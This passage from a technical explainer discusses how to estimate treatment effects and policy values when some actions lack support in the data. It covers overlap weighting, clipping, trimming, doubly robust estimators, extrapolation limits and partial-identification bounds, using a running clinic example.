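Overlap weights give each treated unit the weight $1-e(x)$ and each untreated unit the weight $e(x)$. Each unit's weight is therefore its probability of having received the other treatment, so it cannot exceed 1. In the thin clinic with 10,000 patients, the 2,500 treated patients in group A have a total weight of 1,250, and the 100 in group B have a total of 98. The untreated patients in each group have the same total weight as the treated patients.

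Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky prove that these weights give the smallest large-sample variance of any choice of $h$ if the outcome noise has the same variance $v$ for treated and untreated units and at all covariate values. For a given $h$, the variance due to this noise is approximately

$$\frac{v}{n}\;\frac{E\big[h^2/\{e(1-e)\}\big]}{(E[h])^2}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how small this can be. Write $h$ as a product of two factors and apply the inequality:

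$$(E[h])^2=\left(E\left[\frac{h}{\sqrt{e(1-e)}}\,\sqrt{e(1-e)}\right]\right)^2\le E\left[\frac{h^2}{e(1-e)}\right]E[e(1-e)].$$

The variance is therefore at least $v/(n\,E[e(1-e)])$, with equality only when the two factors are proportional, which requires $h\propto e(1-e)$.

Overlap weighting counts each kind of patient according to how precisely the data measure the effect on them. The most precise weighting also depends on how noisy each group's outcomes are. If outcomes in group A had 20 times the variance of those in group B, the most precise weighting would favour group B, and the average effect would be −1.66 instead of +1.56. The patients for whom the effect is easiest to measure may not be the ones a doctor or policymaker is asking about.

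A least-squares regression of the outcome on treatment, with a separate intercept for each covariate group, also weights each group's effect by the group's size times $e(1-e)$, even though the analyst doesn't specify those weights. In the thin clinic, the treatment coefficient would be +1.56. An analyst who interprets this coefficient as the average treatment effect would get the sign wrong, even after adjusting for the only confounder.

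When the propensities come from a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood, overlap weights also make the treated and untreated averages of every covariate in the model exactly equal. This is useful, but equal averages are therefore not evidence that the propensity model is right.

Changing the population sometimes makes little difference to the result. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky reanalysed data on 5,735 critically ill patients, of whom 2,184 had a catheter inserted into the heart to measure its function. Using overlap weighting, they estimated that the procedure reduced 30-day survival by 6.5 percentage points (standard error 1.3). Ordinary inverse weighting gave 5.9 points (standard error 2.5).

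### Clipping

Clipping changes the weights after the analyst has chosen the target. With a cap of $c$, any importance weight above $c$ becomes $c$. The expected value of the capped IPS estimator is

$$E_x\Big[\sum_a \min\{\pi(a\mid x),\,c\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\}\,\mu(x,a)\Big].$$

For "treat everybody" in the thin clinic, a cap of 10 leaves group A's weight at 2 but reduces group B's from 50 to 10. The estimator therefore gives group B's average outcome under treatment only $10\times0.02=20\%$ of its full weight, and it converges to $\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac12(0.2)(-4)=0.6$. The remaining 80% is counted as zero, as unsupported actions are in ordinary IPS. Untreated patients have weights of at most 2, so the cap does not affect them, and the estimated treatment effect is also +0.6.

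Some mixture of groups A and B has an average effect of 0.6 only by coincidence. Suppose instead that treatment did nothing, and that patients in group A always scored 0 and patients in group B always scored 10. The average effect would be zero in every population, but the capped estimate of the mean under treatment would be 1, against 5 without treatment, giving an estimated effect of −4. Normalizing the weights would change this to −3.3, which is still wrong because the capped treated group contains too few patients from group B to match the untreated group.

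Clipping is better understood as accepting some bias to reduce the variance of an estimate of the original target. Ionides (2008) proves in *Truncated Importance Sampling* that both the bias and the variance go to zero as the sample size $n$ grows, provided the cap on the weights rises with $n$ but more slowly than $n$. This holds even when extreme weights give the uncapped estimator infinite variance. Ionides recommends a cap of about $\sqrt n$.

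With 100 patients in the thin clinic, this rule gives a cap of 10. The root mean squared error is 1.66, compared with 2.01 without a cap, so the biased estimator is closer to the truth on average. With 10,000 patients, the rule gives a cap of 100, which is above every weight and so changes nothing, and the error is 0.20. An analyst who kept the cap at 10 would have an error of 1.60, nearly all of it bias. The rule does not help in the empty clinic, because the proof requires support wherever the target depends on it.

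To evaluate changes to an ad-placement system, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) proposes a harsher version, which sets any weight at or above the limit to zero. The estimator targets a "clipped expectation", the part of the policy's value that comes from well-explored cases. Known bounds on the reward give a range for the rest. In the thin clinic, a limit of 10 removes the treated patients in group B, and the clipped expectation is +1. If outcomes must lie between −4 and +2, group B, which is half the population, adds between −2 and +1, so the mean under treatment lies between −1 and +2.

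The method gives this range separately from the ordinary sampling error. The engineers can reduce a large sampling error by collecting more data of the same kind, but to narrow a wide range they need to change which actions the system tries. The calculation is also valid in the empty clinic, where it gives the same range.

### Comparing the methods on 11 million patients

Li, Schuemie and colleagues compared nine ways of using propensity scores in the records of 11.4 million patients starting treatment for high blood pressure. They used four US databases and 12 pairs of drugs or drug classes. Each propensity model had about 12,000 covariates.

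The study used 160 negative controls, which are outcomes that neither treatment should affect, to measure errors without knowing the drugs' true effects. Any difference in these outcomes between the two groups beyond chance is therefore a sign of bias. Nine methods, 12 comparisons, 160 outcomes and four databases gave 69,120 estimates.

Crump trimming and overlap weighting had the lowest false positive rates. Both methods, as well as one-to-one matching, kept the largest difference in any covariate below the usual limit of 0.1 standard deviations. Matching also had the highest precision and lowest mean squared error in a detailed comparison of the drugs metoprolol and lisinopril. Stürmer trimming had the most false positives in every database. In the metoprolol comparison, 22% of metoprolol patients and 7% of lisinopril patients had arteriosclerotic vascular disease before adjustment. After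 Stürmer trimming and weighting, the figures were 21% and 29%, which reversed the imbalance.

Li, Schuemie and colleagues attribute this to removing patients from the region where the groups overlap. An earlier benchmark found that weighting did worse than matching, which they attribute to the benchmark's use of Stürmer trimming. They also tried empirical calibration, which uses the errors on the negative controls to correct the other estimates and their confidence intervals. Calibration removed most of the differences between methods, except for Stürmer trimming.

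The study is good evidence about confounding, but it doesn't show how much a change of population matters. A negative control has no effect on anybody, so its average effect is zero in every population. The study made its positive controls by shifting the negative-control results by a fixed amount, so they don't test this either. In the thin clinic, trimming would pass such a test and still change the average effect from −1 to +2.

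### Is it right to change the question?

Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky argue that the overlap population is often the one worth studying. It consists mainly of patients who could plausibly have received either treatment, and doctors may be uncertain or divided about how to treat them. The average effect in the whole population compares treating everybody with treating nobody, and few doctors would consider either. Randomized trials also often study people who don't represent any larger population, and researchers accept this to get a fair comparison.

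This argument has some force in the clinic, where doctors hardly ever treat group B, so the effect in group A is probably the more useful number for their next decision. But a propensity near one-half doesn't prove that doctors are unsure. It could also arise if half the doctors were certain the treatment works and the other half were certain it doesn't, or if there were only enough of the drug for half the patients.

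Crump and colleagues make a more modest case for trimming. They say they turn to the trimmed subpopulation only because the effect in the population of primary interest is so hard to estimate. They suggest reporting the precise estimate for the subpopulation alongside the imprecise one for the full population. They also recommend trimming to researchers who want to know whether a treatment harms or benefits at least some group, but it can miss harm. In the thin clinic, trimming finds the benefit in group A but removes the patients who would be harmed, and doctors may rarely treat those patients precisely because they expect harm.

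The main objection is that readers may not know whom the result describes. Hurwitz, Rathnayaka and colleagues (2024) write in *Propensity Score Methods for Confounding Control in Observational Studies of Therapeutics for COVID-19 Infection* that trimming leaves an "obscured target population". In the clinic, "propensity above 0.1" means group A, but with dozens of covariates a doctor can't easily check whether a new patient qualifies. Overlap weighting has the same problem, since no list of inclusion criteria defines its population. Researchers can help by publishing a table of the weighted patients' characteristics.

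The population also depends on how doctors used the treatment. Hurwitz and colleagues give the example of remdesivir, a Covid-19 drug that hospitals used more during the Delta wave than before or after it. Overlap weights could therefore give different results in different periods, even for identical patients. If new guidelines led the thin clinic to treat 10% of group A and 50% of group B, the overlap-weighted effect would fall from +1.56 to −2.41, although the patients and the treatment's effects would be the same.

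Hurwitz and colleagues prefer to exclude subgroups that doctors almost always or never treat, when they can describe those subgroups in words. Even a well-described exclusion can be a problem for policy, because the remaining patients may not represent the population that policymakers care about (Nethery, Mealli and Dominici, 2018). The same issue arises when analysts restrict a learning algorithm to well-supported actions, study only feasible doses, or consider small changes in the odds of treatment.

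Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, object to changing the estimand at all. They also show that trimming can make an estimator lose its double robustness, meaning its ability to tolerate an error in either the outcome model or the propensity model.

In the clinic, suppose an outcome model predicts +2 for every treated patient, but the true outcome in group B is 6 lower. The correction gives each treated patient in group B a weight of 50. These patients are 1% of the total, so the correction adds $0.01\times50\times(-6)=-3$ and moves the estimated mean under treatment from 2 to the correct −1. If the analyst trims group B from the correction but keeps the model's predictions for everyone, the estimate stays at 2.

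Ma and colleagues ran a simulation with a wrong outcome model and a correct propensity model. Without trimming, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time. This fell to 71% with a trimming threshold of 0.05 and 34% with a threshold of 0.10.

They instead trim observations and then estimate what those observations would have contributed, using a polynomial fitted to how contributions change as propensities approach the extreme. In the same simulation, coverage stayed between 94% and 95%. They also applied the method to data on whether expanding Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, reduced deaths. The average width of the confidence bands fell from 68 deaths per 100,000 people to about 17, and the target stayed the same.

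This works only if the contributions change smoothly enough for the remaining data to predict the missing part. In the thin clinic, trimming leaves only patients with a propensity of 0.5, so fitting a polynomial to their data cannot reveal that treatment harms group B.

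## When can an outcome model fill the gap?

Weighting uses the outcomes of people who received the action to represent everyone else. Outcome regression instead fits a model that predicts outcomes from covariates and actions, and applies it to everyone, including people who could not have received the action. If $\hat\mu(x,a)$ is the predicted mean outcome, the estimated value of a target policy is

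$$\hat V_{\text{OR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a).$$

Epidemiologists call this g-computation, and researchers in off-policy evaluation call it the direct method. If the model has a separate mean for every combination of covariates and action, the method is ordinary standardization, and the empty clinic provides no data to estimate the mean for treated patients in group B. A more restrictive model does give an estimate. For example, the treated patients are all in group A, and a model that ignores group and is fitted to them predicts +2 for everyone. The estimate of $E[Y(1)]$ is then +2, although the true value is −1.

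Adding group to the model doesn't help. An interaction term would let the effect of treatment differ between groups, but no record in the empty clinic could determine its coefficient. A penalty on large coefficients, common in machine learning, would set it to zero and give +2 again. Zivich and colleagues describe such restrictions as outside information that the analyst adds to the data. Here the analyst would be adding the false assumption that treatment works equally well in both groups.

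### Interpolation and extrapolation

A fitted model gives a prediction for any covariate values, even those far from the data. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) gives the example of a linear model in which one more year of education adds \$1,000 to annual income. The same model implies that 50 more years would add \$50,000.

Interpolation can be defined as prediction inside the convex hull of the data, and extrapolation as prediction outside it. With one covariate, the hull is the range from the smallest to the largest value. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data points. Suppose a clinic has no treated patients in group B, and we code group B as 1 and treatment as 1. The clinic's records then lie at (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), which form a triangle. Treated patients in group B would be at (1,1), outside the triangle, so predicting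 their outcomes would be extrapolation.

King and Zeng also prove that models can disagree more as predictions move away from the data. Take two models, $g_1$ and $g_2$, that agree at a point $x^*$ in the middle of the data, and suppose their predictions change by at most $L_1$ and $L_2$ per unit of distance. By the triangle inequality,

$$
\begin{aligned}
|g_1(x)-g_2(x)| &\le |g_1(x)-g_1(x^*)|+|g_2(x)-g_2(x^*)|\\
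&\le (L_1+L_2)\,\lVert x-x^*\rVert .
\end{aligned}
$$

If two models agree at age 50 and neither changes by more than 0.1 per year, they can differ by at most 1 at age 55 and at most 6 at age 80. These are upper limits, so the models may still agree far from the data. But if they disagree there, the data can't show which one is right. A confidence interval from either model assumes that the model's form is correct.

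Extrapolation is common in published research. King and Zeng examined a data set that political scientists had used to study the effects of democracy. They asked what would have happened if every autocracy had been a full democracy and vice versa. Answering this required extrapolation for 71.6% of the 5,814 country-years. The data contained autocracies similar to Poland in 1990, but none similar to Canada in 1996. This result depends only on the covariates, so it holds for any outcome.

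The hull can also contain gaps. In the earlier example where all treated patients are 40 or 80, a 60-year-old is inside the hull but far from any treated patient. King and Zeng therefore also measure the share of observations near each point being predicted. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) treats interpolation as a special case of extrapolation and checks whether there are enough data nearby.

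### What happens to double robustness

The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and adds a weighted average of its errors on the logged actions:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat\pi_0$ is the known or estimated logging policy. Sachdeva and colleagues split the sum of predictions into supported and unsupported actions:

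$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[&\sum_{a\notin\,\mathcal U(x_i)}\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\big)\\
&+\sum_{a\in\,\mathcal U(x_i)}\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a)\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The correction is on the first line because every logged action is a supported one. The second line contains only predictions.

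The effect on double robustness is clearest in the bias. If we treat both fitted models as fixed, a supported action appears in the log with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, so its expected correction is $\pi_0\,(\pi/\hat\pi_0)\,(\mu-\hat\mu)$. Subtracting the true value from the expected estimate gives

$$
\text{bias}=E_x\Big[\sum_{a\notin\,\mathcal U(x)}\pi\,(\hat\mu-\mu)\Big(1-\frac{\pi_0}{\hat\pi_0}\Big)\Big]+E_x\Big[\sum_{a\in\,\mathcal U(x)}\pi\,(\hat\mu-\mu)\Big].
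$$

The first term is the product of the outcome model's error and the propensity error, so it is zero if either model is right. The second term contains only the outcome model's error, so even perfect knowledge of the logging policy can't correct a wrong prediction for an unsupported action.

In the empty clinic, the model predicts +2 for treated patients in group A, and they all have an outcome of +2. The errors are zero, so the correction is also zero, and the doubly robust estimate equals the regression estimate of +2. IPS gives 1, which is closer to the true value of −1. In the thin clinic, the correction brings the same prediction to −1, as in the earlier example about trimming.

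The standard error does not measure this bias. If outcomes varied around each group's mean with variance 1, the average for the 2,500 treated patients would have a standard error of 0.02, but the estimate would still be wrong by 3. The outcome model does avoid one problem with IPS, whose error can change when a constant is added to every outcome. If the clinic adds 10 to every outcome, the model's prediction also rises by 10, so its error stays at +3.

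### When both models are slightly wrong

The correction can also cause trouble when every action has support but some propensities are small. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated a population with a mean outcome of 210, where about half of the outcomes were missing. This is the same problem as estimating $E[Y(1)]$ when half of the people are untreated. Four variables determined the outcomes and the chance of observing them, but the analyst saw only distorted versions of them.

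The analyst's models looked good. In one sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance, and standard checks found no serious problem with either model. The table gives the root mean squared errors for 1,000 people, and its weighting estimates use normalized weights.

| Models that are right | Regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.17 | 1.81 | 1.17 |
| Propensity only | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
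| Outcome only | 1.17 | 12.10 | 1.49 |
| Neither | 1.72 | 12.10 | 157.21 |

The doubly robust estimator did well if either model was right. When both were wrong, its error was about 90 times that of regression, and larger than its error with 200 people (12.96). This was largely because a few samples had enormous weights, but its median error was also higher than that of regression (5.32 compared with 1.15).

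*Comment* (Robins, Sued and colleagues, 2007), a reply to Kang and Schafer, repeated the simulation and traced the worst estimate, a mean of −2,213, to one person. That person's weight should have been about 39, but the wrong propensity model made it 17,068. The reply attributed the success of regression to luck, because the wrong linear model happened to extrapolate well to the people with missing outcomes.

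To test this, they hid the outcomes that had been visible and revealed the ones that had been missing. With both models wrong, regression now had an error of 5.2, compared with 3.0 to 3.4 for the doubly robust estimators. The population and the distorted covariates were the same as before, so neither simulation shows which method is better in general.

Some versions of the doubly robust estimator are more stable. When Robins and colleagues repeated the original simulation, dividing the correction by the average weight reduced the error from 84 to 14, and refitting the outcome model with weights reduced it to about 3. They prefer estimators whose estimates always stay within the range of possible outcomes. Without that restriction, one person with a propensity below 1/17,000 in a study of 1,000 people could produce an estimated proportion above 17.

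More flexible models don't remove the problem. Rostami and Saarela (2022), in *Normalized Augmented Inverse Probability Weighting with Neural Network Predictions*, found that neural networks can predict treatment almost perfectly when the covariates include strong confounders or instruments, which makes the correction unstable. Normalizing helped, but both the normalized and unnormalized estimators performed poorly unless the networks' coefficients were penalized.

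When weights vary this much, Robins and colleagues recommend either not estimating the population mean or reporting how the estimate changes across many pairs of models. If the propensity model is right and support is complete, changing the outcome model should make little difference to the estimate in a large sample. In the empty clinic, even with the correct propensities, the estimate is +2 if the outcome model predicts +2 for treated patients in group B, and −1 if it predicts −4. Such a difference can reveal missing support, but only if the analyst tries models that make different predictions for group B.

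### Four remedies for a log with missing actions

Sachdeva and colleagues compared four ways to learn a policy when some actions have no support. The table shows each one applied to "treat everybody" in the empty clinic, assuming that −4 is the lowest possible outcome.

| Remedy | Treatment of unsupported actions | Result for "treat everybody" |
|---|---|---|
| Action restriction | Removes them from every policy | Becomes "treat A only", with value 1 |
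| Worst-case imputation | Gives them the lowest possible reward | Estimated value −1 |
| Regression imputation | Gives them a predicted reward | Estimated value +2 |
| Policy restriction | Excludes policies that choose them too often | Excluded if the limit is below 50% |

Action restriction changes the policy, so its estimate is correct for the restricted policy rather than the original one. It also requires the system to calculate the logging policy's probabilities for every new request, and after several rounds of learning the system may have to do so for a series of old policies.

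Worst-case imputation makes sense if engineers left out actions because they expected them to do badly. In the clinic example, it gives the right value only because treatment in group B has the worst possible outcome. If outcomes could be as low as −10, the estimate would be $1+\tfrac12(-10)=-4$. When the lowest possible reward is zero, worst-case imputation is identical to ordinary IPS.

Policy restriction sets a limit $\kappa$ on the support divergence, the average probability of choosing an unsupported action. With $\kappa=0.1$, a policy in the empty clinic can treat at most 20% of group B, which limits the resulting loss to 0.4 instead of 2. One minus the average importance weight estimates the divergence, so the learner can enforce the limit without an outcome model. Using a Lagrange multiplier, the problem becomes one of maximizing

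$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,(r_i+k)$$

for a suitable constant $k$. This is IPS with a shifted reward scale. IPS counts unsupported actions as zero, so raising every observed reward makes them less attractive. The arbitrary zero point that misled the learner earlier becomes a setting that the analyst can choose.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested these methods on the same image and credit-card data as plain IPS. The images were small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. An action was a guess at which of ten classes a photograph belonged to, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. For the credit-card data, they used 20 features as the context and another eight as the rewards of eight possible actions. Because they knew the reward of every action, they could measure each learned policy's true performance.

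Action restriction did poorly on both data sets, probably because it often removed the best action. Regression imputation usually did better than worst-case imputation. The doubly robust estimator and policy restriction did well on both data sets. After the shift to negative rewards, which made plain IPS much worse, policy restriction was the only purely IPS-based method that still did well.

Sachdeva and colleagues then weakened the outcome model by training it on fewer of the input features. The direct method, regression imputation and the doubly robust estimator all performed much worse. Policy restriction was unaffected because it uses no outcome model, and the researchers recommend it for most practical applications. With 81% of actions unsupported, the policy it produced classified 84.7% of the photographs correctly, while the network behind the logging policy was only 57% accurate.

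This result still depends on extrapolation. A class that lacked support for one photograph usually had support for similar ones, so the policy network could apply what it had learned from them. It could not do this for an entirely new action, which has no such examples. An analyst with no limit in mind must also guess at the missing rewards to choose $k$. Sachdeva and colleagues base this guess on the rewards of the rarest supported actions, which works if never-taken actions resemble rarely taken ones.

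### What can justify extrapolation

An outcome model can fill a gap if we have reasons outside the data to trust it there. One possible reason is a known mechanism, like the blood marker that let us learn about treatment in group B from its untreated patients.

An outcome model can also fill the gap if its mathematical form is correct. Tran-The and colleagues consider rewards that are linear in the context, with separate coefficients for each action. If the logging policy chose an action in sufficiently varied contexts, a regression can recover that action's coefficients, and therefore its reward even in contexts where the policy never chose it. But if an action never appears in the log, there is no data to estimate its coefficients.

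In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) accept that their distance measures may be too cautious when a researcher's assumptions about the model are correct, but they add that researchers usually can't be certain they are.

Extrapolation makes estimates less precise even when the model has the correct form. Suppose half the treated patients are 40 years old and half are 60, and the outcome is linear in age. The prediction at 50 is the average of the two groups' mean outcomes. The prediction at 80 is twice the older group's mean minus the younger group's mean, which has ten times the variance. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) lets the analyst control the degree of extrapolation by penalizing the weights that an estimator gives to the observations. The analyst can then trade bias against variance, a balance that the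 regression formula would otherwise fix.

Data from elsewhere can replace some of these assumptions. Natsubori and colleagues use logs from other hospitals or similar sources, so an action needs support in only one source. Their estimator is unbiased if the outcome model correctly predicts how rewards differ between the sources, even if it gets their overall level wrong. The target hospital's own data can't confirm those differences for an action that is new to that hospital.

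One test of the method used data from a video-sharing app, with ten simulated sources and 30 videos. When the target source averaged one record per video, the best competing method had 6.8 times the mean squared error of this one. But the sources differed only in their mix of users and their logging policies. A given user had the same expected response to a video in every source, which favours borrowing data.

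In *Accounting for Missing Data in Public Health Research*, Zivich, Shook-Sa and colleagues (2025) use a statistical model where the data have support and outside information where they don't. They estimate the average systolic blood pressure of Americans aged 2 to 17 from a national survey that didn't measure it in children under 8, who made up 34% of the population.

| Method | Estimated mean (mm Hg) | 95% confidence interval |
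|---|---|---|
| Average of the measured children | 104.7 | 104.1 to 105.3 |
| Linear extrapolation by age | 101.6 | 100.8 to 102.4 |
| Survey data plus published blood pressures | 100.5 | 99.9 to 101.0 |

The linear method assumes that the trend from age 8 to 17 also holds from 2 to 7. The combined method assumes that published blood pressures for children of the same age, sex and height apply to the children in the survey. Their estimates differ by 1.1 points overall, or about 3 points among the younger children.

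The published figures also covered older children, so the researchers could compare them with the survey's own measurements. The averages were close, though the survey's were consistently lower at ages 15 to 17. This comparison supports using the published figures, but it can't confirm that they are right for children under 8. If no reliable outside data exist, the researchers suggest trying a range of plausible values for the missing group, such as means from 70 to 120.

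## What can be bounded without trusting a model?

Partial identification is a systematic way of trying a range of values for missing outcomes. The analyst reports every value of the estimand compatible with the data and the stated assumptions, instead of a single estimate. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make it more likely to exclude the truth.

### Using only the range of outcomes

Suppose that the clinic measures outcomes on a scale from −5 to 5. In the empty clinic, we don't know how patients in group B would respond to treatment, but their mean outcome must lie somewhere on this scale. Hence

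$$\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac12(-5)=-1.5\;\le\;E[Y(1)]\;\le\;\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac12(5)=3.5.$$

The mean without treatment is 0, so the average treatment effect also lies between −1.5 and 3.5. The true value of −1 is inside this range.

The same argument works for any policy. Let outcomes lie between $\ell$ and $u$, and split the policy's value into supported and unsupported actions:

$$V(\pi)=E_x\Big[\sum_{a\notin\,\mathcal U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big]+E_x\Big[\sum_{a\in\,\mathcal U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big].$$

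The data identify the first term. In the second, every $\mu(x,a)$ lies between $\ell$ and $u$, and the probabilities add up, on average, to the support divergence $\mathcal D$. The second term therefore lies between $\ell\,\mathcal D$ and $u\,\mathcal D$, and the width of the range for $V(\pi)$ is

$$(u-\ell)\,\mathcal D,$$

the unsupported share times the range of outcomes. In the empty clinic, this is $10\times\tfrac12=5$. By the two-worlds argument, neither more data of the same kind nor a better estimator can reduce it.

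These bounds are easy to compute because the IPS estimate converges to the first term, and one minus the average importance weight estimates $\mathcal D$. In the empty clinic, IPS gives 1 and the divergence is ½, so the bounds are $1-2.5$ and $1+2.5$.

Researchers call such ranges Manski bounds. Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, and James Robins, working independently, derived bounds that require neither positivity nor exchangeability. Without exchangeability, an analyst cannot infer anything about the untreated patients in group A from the outcomes of the treated patients in that group. The average effect in the empty clinic could then be anywhere from −4.5 to 5.5. These bounds always include zero, because in any data set each patient's missing outcome could equal the recorded one, which would mean that treatment affected nobody.

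Keeping exchangeability rules out that world, because the benefit in group A is then a real effect. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, point out that the bounds can then exclude zero if the unsupported group is small compared with the effect elsewhere. In the empty clinic, the bounds would exclude zero if group B made up less than two-sevenths of the patients.

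Susmann and colleagues also apply worst-case bounds to people with small but positive propensities. The data identify the effect on these people, but sometimes there are too few of them to estimate it precisely. For example, if an outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the usual 95% confidence interval for its mean with three treated people has a width of about 1.1, even though the mean must lie between 0 and 1. Susmann and colleagues calculate bounds for several propensity cutoffs and use the narrowest interval, with a correction for having tried more than one. In their simulations, which had many small propensities, the resulting intervals were narrower than ordinary confidence intervals and contained the true effect more often.

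### Limiting how fast outcomes can change

Manski bounds allow a patient's expected outcome under treatment to be −5 even if nearly identical patients average +2. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, rule this out by limiting how quickly the mean outcome can change between contexts:

$$|\mu(x,a)-\mu(x',a)|\le L\,d(x,x'),$$

where $d$ is a distance between contexts and $L$ is the slope limit. (The paper's introduction states the overlap condition the wrong way round, but the method uses the correct one.)

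For each action, the analyst first fits an outcome model $\hat\mu$ and uses it only in contexts where the action has support. Let $t_i$ be a candidate for the mean outcome of the action in context $x_i$. The lower bound on the unsupported part of the policy's value is the solution of a linear program:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{t_1,\dots,t_n}\quad &\frac1n\sum_{i:\,\pi_0(a\mid x_i)=0}\pi(a\mid x_i)\,t_i\\
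\text{subject to}\quad &|t_i-t_j|\le L\,d(x_i,x_j)\ \text{ for all } i,j,\\
&t_i=\hat\mu(x_i,a)\ \text{ where } \pi_0(a\mid x_i)>0,\\
&\ell\le t_i\le u.
\end{aligned}
$$

Maximizing instead of minimizing gives the upper bound. A general-purpose solver could take on the order of $n^5$ steps in the worst case, but Khan and colleagues prove that the solution has a simple formula. For each unsupported context,

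$$t_i=\max\Big\{\ell,\ \max_{j:\,\pi_0(a\mid x_j)>0}\big[\hat\mu(x_j,a)-L\,d(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big\}.$$

Every supported context sets a minimum for $t_i$, and the highest minimum applies. The formula can ignore the constraints between pairs of unsupported contexts because of the triangle inequality. Suppose context 1 has support and contexts 2 and 3 don't. Going from 1 to 3 through 2 gives a minimum of $\hat\mu(x_1,a)-L\,d(x_1,x_2)-L\,d(x_2,x_3)$. The direct route is never longer, so its minimum is at least as high. Each $t_i$ can therefore take its lowest permitted value without affecting the others, and computing all of them takes only about $n^2$ steps.

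Suppose groups A and B in the empty clinic are one unit apart. Treated patients in group A average +2, so the mean for treated patients in group B lies between $2-L$ and $2+L$ and within the scale.

| Slope limit $L$ | Mean of $Y(1)$ in group B | Average treatment effect | Includes the true value of −1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 3 | −1 to 5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | No |
| 6 | −4 to 5 | −1 to 3.5 | Yes, at the lower end |
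| 7 or more | −5 to 5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | Yes |

A limit of 0 gives the same answer as the outcome model that ignored group. A limit of 3 gives a range of only positive values, and all of them are wrong because the true difference between the groups is 6.

Assuming smoothness also makes the bounds harder to estimate. When only the outcome range is assumed, the mean squared error of the estimated endpoints shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With a slope limit and $d$ continuous covariates, Khan and colleagues prove that the best guaranteed rate is about $n^{-2/(d+2)}$. For eight covariates, ten times as much data would reduce this error by only about 37%. Standard confidence intervals aren't available at this rate.

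### Two tests with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested the method on real data with artificial logging policies, so they could check the bounds against the truth. The first data set described 1,299 yeast proteins with eight features, each between 0 and 1. An action was a guess at which of four classes a protein belonged to, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. The target policy used the probabilities from a logistic regression. The logging policy used the same probabilities but never took an action whose probability was below 5%.

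The table shows how often the true value was inside the estimated range, after widening the range by 0.01 at each end.

| Slope limit | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| None (Manski bounds) | 75% | 96% | 99% |

Slope limits of 1 and 2 failed in large samples because the fitted outcome model was steeper than those limits even where actions had support. The linear program then had no solution, which counted as a miss. The ranges are not confidence intervals, and the supported part of the value is itself an estimate, so even Manski bounds, whose assumption was certainly true, missed the target in a quarter of the small samples.

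Khan and colleagues compared their ranges with those of a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for learning policies, using a simplified version of this test with each feature reduced to high or low. The older method's ranges were 43% to 58% wider. They include a margin for error in the outcome model, which helps when choosing a cautious policy but makes estimates of a given policy's value less precise.

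The second test used 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site picked featured articles at random. Khan and colleagues simulated a more selective logging policy, under which users who scored 0.5 or less on one feature saw only the articles expected to do well. They used the 10,086 visits consistent with this policy to evaluate policies with a lower cutoff, which would show the other articles to some of those users.

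| Cutoff of the target policy | Visits with missing support | Reduction in width compared with Manski bounds, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

An outcome model alone overestimated the click rate, most of all at the lowest cutoffs, where the range was also widest. With larger slope limits, the ranges consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the fully random data. Manski bounds are easy to improve on here because they allow for the possibility that every user clicks on every article the log doesn't cover.

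### Choosing the slope limit

Khan and colleagues advise treating $L$ as a sensitivity parameter, a number that the analyst varies to see which conclusions still hold, rather than committing to one value. In the Yahoo data, for example, the policy with a cutoff of 0.3 would have a click rate of at least 4.5% if $L$ were 0.5 or less. In the empty clinic, the lower bound is $2-L/2$, so it supports the claim that treatment does good on average only if $L$ is below 4. A doctor can then consider whether two such groups could differ by that much.

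Data can show that a limit is too low but not that it is high enough, because outcomes may change faster where nobody has received the action. If the mean outcome changes by 3 per unit of distance where the action has support, $L$ must be at least 3, but it could be larger. As in the two-worlds argument, the records would be the same if the missing outcomes were steeper. In the empty clinic, the treated patients all belong to one group, so their outcomes can't be used to estimate a slope. The untreated patients average 0 in both groups, so an analyst who borrowed their slope would choose a limit of 0.

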